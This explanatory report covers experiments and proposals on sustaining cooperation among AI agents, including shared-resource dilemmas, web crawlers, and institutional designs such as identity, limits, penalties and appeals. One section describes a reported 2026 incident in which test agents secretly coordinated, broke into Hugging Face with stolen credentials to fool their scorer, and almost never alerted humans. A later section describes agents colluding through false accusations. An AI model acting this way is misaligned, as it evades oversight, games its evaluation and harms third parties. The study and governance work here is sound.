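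Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, the gain from cooperation fell to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99%, because users left the models that used these mechanisms badly. They could not apply this method to reputation, where partners keep changing. The results are encouraging, particularly for repetition, which needs no one to enforce it. But users in the calculation could choose only among these six configurations, and a model designed to exploit them might do better.

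### Voting on a rule

The agents in these tests wrote the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed one, and then all agents marked the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, and ties were settled at random. Agents then decided whether to accept the winning contract or, in the mediator tests, whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

Most proposals were sound. In the shared project, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Voting made occasional bad proposals less harmful because a group needs only one good proposal. If each agent has an 80% chance of proposing a sound contract, three agents will produce at least one about 99% of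 the time.

A vote can also settle what a rule means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told agents that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Agents could solve this coordination problem by voting on what each number means.

Agreeing on a norm is less useful in a dilemma if nothing enforces it, because an agent still gains by refusing to help. Ostrom's experiments suggest that people do better when they can talk and choose their own penalties, but these tests of language models do not separate the effect of voting from the effect of enforcement. Separating them would require one test in which agents vote on a norm that nobody enforces, and another in which the experimenters impose a good contract without a vote.

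### The sizes tested

| Mechanism | Experiment | Kind of agent | Players per game | Largest population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party punishment | Schmid and colleagues | Learning agents | 2 | 128 |
| Direct punishment with a bounty | Dasgupta and Musolesi | Learning agents | 2 | 30 |
| Partner choice, with punishment | Dasgupta and Musolesi | Learning agents | 2 | 30 |
| Record of recent donations | Vallinder and Hughes | Language models | 2 | 12 |
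| Published gossip | Zhu and colleagues | Language models | 2 | 9 |
| Voluntary sanctions | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Language models | Up to 7 | 7 |
| Repetition, mediators, contracts and votes | Tewolde and colleagues | Language models | 2 or 3 | 3 |

The most directly supported claim is that punishment keeps working as a population of learning agents grows from five to 30, provided that agents benefit from punishing and information stays accurate. Wu and Xiao's public record still reached agents in much larger populations, but it made their fixed-rule agents less cooperative. For language models, the table's only evidence on how group size changes a mechanism's effect compares two players with three, so any claim that gossip, mediators or contracts would sustain cooperation among hundreds of language-model agents is extrapolation.

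Gossip might sustain cooperation in larger populations, since its equilibrium condition does not include population size, but agents would have to read a much longer log. If 1,000 agents meet in pairs, they produce 500 messages per round, or up to 75,000 words at the experiment's limit of 150 words per message. Vallinder and Hughes kept their records short partly because the models they tried could not make use of a full history. A search tool that retrieved only the messages about an agent's current partner would probably solve this problem, but an experiment with nine agents is too small to test it.

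Contracts can still make contributing worthwhile in large groups. Suppose 100 agents share a project in which a contribution of 1 produces 3 for the group. Each contributor loses 0.97, so a contract that pays each contributor 0.01 from every other member is enough to cover the loss. Getting everyone to sign is harder. If each agent independently accepts a good contract 95% of the time, all of them accept it 86% of the time in a group of three, but only 0.6% of the time in a group of 100. Someone must also check every contribution and collect every payment. In the experiments, software did this at no cost to the agents.

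A contract could instead take effect without unanimous agreement, but then agents could refuse to sign and still share the benefits. In the group of 100, at least 34 would have to sign and contribute for the signatories to come out ahead. With exactly 34, each signatory would gain 0.02 and each of the other 66 agents would gain 1.02. If withdrawing cancelled the contract, no signatory would want to withdraw, but every agent would prefer to be one of the 66 who didn't sign.

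## Proposals for governing large populations of AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the game and the rules. In two cases from 2025 and 2026, large numbers of automated agents operated when nobody had designed rules for how they should deal with one another. AI agents in one case cooperated on a scale their developer had tried to prevent, and automated programs in the other overloaded websites they all used.

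### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three people from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. The three report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

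Perhaps a third of the tasks had no solution of the kind the instructions demanded, and many agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In under a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and developed conventions for claiming ownership of shared resources, asking others to hold off, and vetoing plans. These conventions did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead.

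Direct reciprocity cannot explain much of this cooperation, because agents about to run out of computing budget passed their notes to others and volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results, although they would not be around to receive anything in return. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the behaviour "peer altruism" and reports that the agents did not free-ride.

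The incident therefore counts against the idea that agents in large populations cooperate only when they expect favours in return or when someone has designed an institution for them. But it is a weak test, because the agents had little conflict of interest. A way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and many volunteers believed that their own tasks were already lost. About 95% of the agents also ran on the same model, and a researcher told the investigators that agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some situations. At least one agent proposed a kind of experiment that several others then tried, but cancelled its own attempt because of the risk to its task.

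An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, strengthen the group or return favours. The last category combines altruism with reciprocity, so it doesn't show how often agents were returning favours. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely.

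### Crawlers on small websites

Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their contents, often to collect training data for language models. Most are much simpler than the agents in the July incident, but Willis and colleagues cite them as an example of AI development already damaging shared resources.

DeVault, the founder of SourceHut, a small site that hosts software projects, complained in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) that crawlers were causing dozens of brief outages a week and taking up between 20% and 100% of DeVault's working time. The site's terms of service already had rules for automated visitors, allowing access for purposes such as archiving and open research (DeVault, 2025, *You cannot have our user's data*). The crawlers ignored the site's instructions, so SourceHut installed a technical barrier called Anubis.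 In August 2026, SourceHut (2026) was still blaming crawlers for outages.

Kernel.org, which hosts the code of the Linux operating system, has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Linuxiac's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, it receives about 6 million requests a day for pages that each show one change to the code. Between 14 and 16 of its 90 processor cores only prepare those pages for crawlers. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site, says this work takes more computing power than all legitimate use (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Creepy crawlies*).

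Ryabitsev, who posts as Ryabitsev-Prime, explains that the site cannot simply block the crawlers because they make about four requests from each internet address and then abandon it, before administrators can recognise it as a crawler's. At four requests per address, a million requests come from about 250,000 addresses.

Crawlers that spread their requests across a million addresses are close to the worst case for direct reciprocity, because a site can refuse a visitor for past misconduct only if it recognises that visitor. The companies behind the crawlers may return thousands of times a day, but the site almost never sees the same address twice, so it cannot distinguish a handful of companies from a million unrelated visitors. Even if there were few companies, the site would still be unable to tell which one was visiting.

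Anubis makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. This takes little work for one reader, but the work adds up for a crawler that loads millions of pages. Like the tokens in the experiments by Camera and colleagues, Anubis works without keeping track of who did what. On Kernel.org, it blocks about two-thirds of requests.

Crawlers are an imperfect example of an unmanaged commons. Herders who ruin a shared pasture lose their own livelihood, but a company that overloads SourceHut loses very little, and the site's owners and users bear most of the harm. One careless company could therefore do similar damage by itself. Some of the damage does not benefit the company, since a crawler could copy a whole project at once and read it elsewhere, as Ryabitsev points out.

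### A thousand assistants and one service

Willis and colleagues describe a case that better fits the idea of a commons. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that can handle only a limited number of requests. The assistants are anonymous, cannot negotiate and act too quickly for users to approve each request.

Suppose the service can answer 10,000 requests a minute and 1,000 assistants use it. Each assistant can send either its fair share of 10 requests a minute or 20. Overload wastes capacity on failed and repeated requests. If every assistant sends 20, the service answers only 5,000 requests a minute, and smaller overloads waste proportionately less. Each assistant's share of the answers equals its share of the requests.

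| Assistants sending 20 requests | Answers for each assistant sending 10 | Answers for each assistant sending 20 | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | 10,000 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 17.3 | 9,500 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | – | 5.0 | 5,000 |

An assistant always gets about twice as many answers by sending 20 requests, but if they all do so, each gets half as many as it would if they all showed restraint. This is a social dilemma in a group of 1,000. Designers could try to solve it by making the assistants more restrained, dividing them into small groups, or setting up an institution.

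### Building restraint into each agent

Developers could train models to favour outcomes that are good for the group, or write concern for collective welfare into their default instructions. Willis and colleagues suggest testing both. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project by the psychologist Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who co-wrote the model of conflicting local and global reputations. The project draws on Levine's research into how people decide when they may break a rule, and will test incentives and institutions as well as changes to agents' dispositions.

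People sometimes test an action by asking "What if everybody did that?" Here the test gives the right answer, because if everybody sent 20 requests, each would get 5 answers. It also allows sensible exceptions. If only 400 assistants needed the service, they could all send 20 requests without overloading it. Levine and colleagues found in 2020 that people's judgments depend on how many others would want to do the same.

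A larger population does not directly weaken this kind of restraint, but each assistant has to know the service's capacity and how many others need it. An assistant cannot observe either, so the service would have to publish both.

Competition between users is a bigger problem. If 900 assistants show restraint, the service still provides 95% of the answers it could, but the other 100 get twice as much as the rest. Users who compare results then have a reason to switch, and in simulations by Willis and colleagues, this kind of imitation drove out most cooperative strategies in large groups. A developer could make restraint hard to turn off, but only in its own models.

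Instructions are also an unreliable way to produce restraint. Willis and colleagues asked for cooperative strategies using the words "altruistic", "benevolent", "prosocial" and "collective". In their shared-resource game, all three models responded to "collective" with strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those produced by the other three words. More careful moral reasoning might help, but it can be inconsistent too. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 test in which four leading models changed their moral judgments in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

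### Keeping groups small and partners stable

Another approach recreates the conditions in which reciprocity works. It draws on the federations that Ostrom found in large irrigation systems and on simulations in which agents with fixed partners kept cooperating.

Suppose the service divides the 1,000 assistants into 100 permanent teams of ten and gives each team 100 answers a minute. If one member sends 20 requests, its teammates drop from 10 answers to 8.6, a loss they can easily notice. If all 1,000 assistants shared one limit, the same behaviour would reduce each of the others' answers by less than 0.2%. An assistant with little to do can also lend part of its allowance to a busy teammate, which returns the favour later. Direct reciprocity can sustain this lending because the same ten assistants keep meeting.

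The teams would need to lend unused capacity to one another, because small groups cope badly with uneven demand. Suppose each assistant has an even chance of needing 20 answers or none in any given minute. Total demand from 1,000 assistants would then typically vary by about 3% around the service's capacity, but demand from a team of ten would vary by about 32% around its allowance, so some teams would run short while others left capacity unused. Teams could arrange the lending through representatives, who could themselves meet in groups of ten.

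This arrangement still needs someone to enforce each team's allowance. Otherwise a team can take from the other 99, and its members have every reason to approve. Schnell and Muthukrishna modelled this conflict between local and global cooperation. An assistant with several names could also join several teams. Small groups therefore reduce a central authority's work but do not remove the need for one.

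### Building institutions

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that aligning individual models will not be enough, because the same agents can produce very different results under different rules. It draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by AI agents.

The first principle is that those who benefit from a collective good should contribute to it. In an AI-run journal, for example, operators would earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other papers. The operator owes reviews to the journal rather than to whoever reviewed its own work, so this is not direct reciprocity, and no two agents have to meet again. The second principle is that those with authority should answer for their decisions. Editors would keep their positions only if they performed well, and authors could appeal to independent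 reviewers.

The third principle is to separate jobs that require different judgments, such as deciding whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves. The fourth is to keep opinions independent by choosing reviewers that come from different operators and, where possible, use different kinds of model, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The fifth is to keep findings open to correction after publication and reward agents for checking them. The sixth is that people should decide the goals and acceptable risks while agents choose their methods. The seventh is that designers should test and revise the rules.

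Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that uses five of these principles, but presents it as an illustration and has not yet reported results. The principles are therefore hypotheses, supported by good evidence from human institutions but very little from AI agents.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's findings to firms that use AI agents. Harré starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to separate competition within groups from competition between them:

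average growth × change in average performance = Cov(growth, performance) between firms + average Cov(growth, performance) within firms.

Cov, or covariance, is positive when better performers also grow or spread faster. Suppose performance means how much an agent contributes to its firm. If agents that take computing power from their colleagues look successful, managers may deploy more of them. That would make the second term negative, even while firms with fewer such agents outgrow their rivals. Rules such as Ostrom's can help by reducing the advantage of agents that harm their firm. The equation separates the growth of firms from the spread of agents within them, but it does not show which rules would work.

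Other researchers have considered using markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget. In the shared service, such an auction would let assistants with urgent work bid for extra answers without giving richer users an advantage.

### Rules for the shared service

An institution for the service could have five parts. This example has 1,000 operators (the people or companies responsible for the assistants), with one assistant each.

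| Part | Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every assistant belongs to a registered operator, and all of an operator's assistants share one allowance. | An agent gets a second allowance or escapes a bad record by copying or renaming itself. |
| Records | The service logs how many requests each operator makes. Operators can see their own records, and everyone can see the total. | The total alone does not reveal who caused an overload. |
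| Limits | When the service is busy, each operator gets at most 10 answers a minute. | Greedy assistants gain at the expense of restrained ones. |
| Penalties | An operator that registers under false names loses part of its allowance, and repeat offenders lose more. | Cheating pays if the service only stops the cheats it catches. |
| Appeals | Someone independent of the service can cancel a penalty and correct the record. | The service makes mistakes or treats some operators unfairly. |

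Most of the benefit comes from the limit. If the service can tell operators apart and ignores requests above the limit, an assistant gains nothing by sending 20, so the dilemma disappears without anyone having to trust, remember or punish anyone else. Enforcing a limit is much easier for an online service than for a village with a shared forest, because every request already passes through the service.

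Penalties are then needed mainly to deter operators from hiding extra assistants. Suppose a false registration brings in 600 extra answers an hour and the service has a 10% chance of detecting it each hour. The penalty must be worth more than 6,000 answers, or ten hours of the operator's normal allowance. Because the service imposes it automatically, no assistant has to give up anything to punish another, which avoids second-order free-riding.

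Large penalties make mistakes more serious, so an appeals process can be essential even when the error rate seems negligible. If 20 of the 1,000 operators cheat, the service catches about two of them an hour. If it also wrongly accuses 0.1% of honest operators each hour, about a third of its penalties will fall on innocent operators.

The other two approaches can still help. Small teams could manage the lending of unused answers, and restrained agents would be less likely to exploit gaps in the rules.

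### Copies and false names

Human institutions often rely on people keeping the same identity. An AI agent can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, or multiply its influence by copying itself. Törnberg proposes holding operators responsible, with records of what their agents did and which models they used, so that the operator can still be fined however often the agent changes its name.

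The agents in the July incident tried to solve a related problem among themselves. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. At least 19 agents adopted the system and sent 429 signed messages. A signature can prove that two messages came from the same sender, but not who is responsible for that sender, and an agent can create a new signature at any time. Signatures also help only if recipients check them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

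Registration suits a service that already requires accounts. It is less suitable for an open website, because it would shut out people who want to read anonymously. Such sites may have to rely on barriers like Anubis, which make heavy use require more computation for everyone without identifying anyone. Agents can also use stolen credentials, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, and the penalty would then fall on the victim of the theft.

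### Captured authorities and harmful rules

Whoever enforces the rules may use them to benefit themselves. For example, the company that owns the shared service might run its own assistants and set limits that favour them. Törnberg recognises that some of the proposed safeguards carry the same risk. Promoting reviewers for good past performance can entrench those who already have power, and an appeals panel may repeat the original bias unless it is independent.

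Dividing the work reduces this risk. One body could set the limits, a second impose penalties and a third hear appeals, with all three publishing their decisions. But if institutions are themselves equilibria, the people or agents in these roles also need reasons to do their jobs honestly. An appeals panel that depends on the service for its income, for instance, would have a reason to side with it.

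Some agents can gain power over others even when there are no official authorities. In the July incident, one agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Nobody had appointed this agent, and the others had no formal way to remove it.

Even an honest authority can enforce a bad rule. A limit of ten answers for everyone would restrict a hospital's assistant as much as a hobbyist's, and stricter enforcement would make this worse. The Centre for Human Progress notes that sanctions can sustain harmful practices as well as cooperation, which Boyd and Richerson had already shown in their model of punishment.

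The veto convention in the July incident served both good and bad ends. It helped agents organise the break-in, but it also stopped one of them from emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, after another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. Levine and Muthukrishna plan to judge the norms that agents adopt against explicit standards of fairness. Törnberg wants people to keep authority over agents' goals and to be accountable to those affected.

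### When cooperation becomes collusion

Agents that can cooperate can also do so at other people's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats collusion as a separate danger from conflict and failed coordination, because colluding agents are cooperating successfully.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 assistants agree to accuse the other 100 of cheating. If the service believes them and cuts off the accused, each of the 900 gets 11.1 answers a minute instead of 10. The 900 have kept their agreement, shared the work and served their users faithfully, so each would pass a test of whether it does what its user wants. The agreement is collusion because it harms outsiders who would never have accepted it.

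By the same standard, the July incident was cooperation among the agents but collusion against OpenAI and Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' activity and found that only three to six agents had considered alerting a human and that none had done so.

In the communities that Ostrom studied, people who shared a resource watched their neighbours because they stood to lose if a neighbour took too much. When every member of a group gains from breaking a rule, none of them has that reason to report it, so the monitoring has to come from outside the group.

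The conditions that sustain reciprocity also support collusion. Stable partners, reliable identities and good records help cartel members reward loyalty and punish defectors. Törnberg accepts that transparency can make agents more accountable but can also make unauthorised coordination easier. Designers can limit this problem by using different arrangements for different tasks. For example, agents that share work could keep the same partners, while agents that check one another's work could come from different operators and change often. In the shared service, the false accusations would fail if the service imposed penalties only for breaches confirmed by its own logs.

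### Whether human institutions will work for AI agents

Institutions for people rely on human reactions to blame, reward and obligation, which AI agents may not share. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that in mixed populations, people may also expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. It cites a 2019 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which bots were better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with bots. Requiring agents to identify themselves may therefore reduce the cooperation they receive, even if it makes them more accountable.

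Some parts of an institution depend less on agents' psychology than others. A service can enforce a limit of ten requests a minute whatever an agent's motives are. A fine on an agent's operator deters a person or company with money to lose, so the agent does not need to fear punishment. Honest review of other agents' work depends much more on the reviewing agent's motives, because it can satisfy the rule with a superficial review.

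Törnberg proposes settling such questions with experiments that place matched populations of agents under different rules. For the shared service, researchers could run the same 1,000 assistants with and without each of the five parts. Testing every combination would take 32 versions. They could also add operators that hide copies, make false accusations or try to influence the appeals panel. These experiments can measure whether agents keep to the goals people set for them, but Törnberg points out that they cannot determine whether those goals are legitimate.
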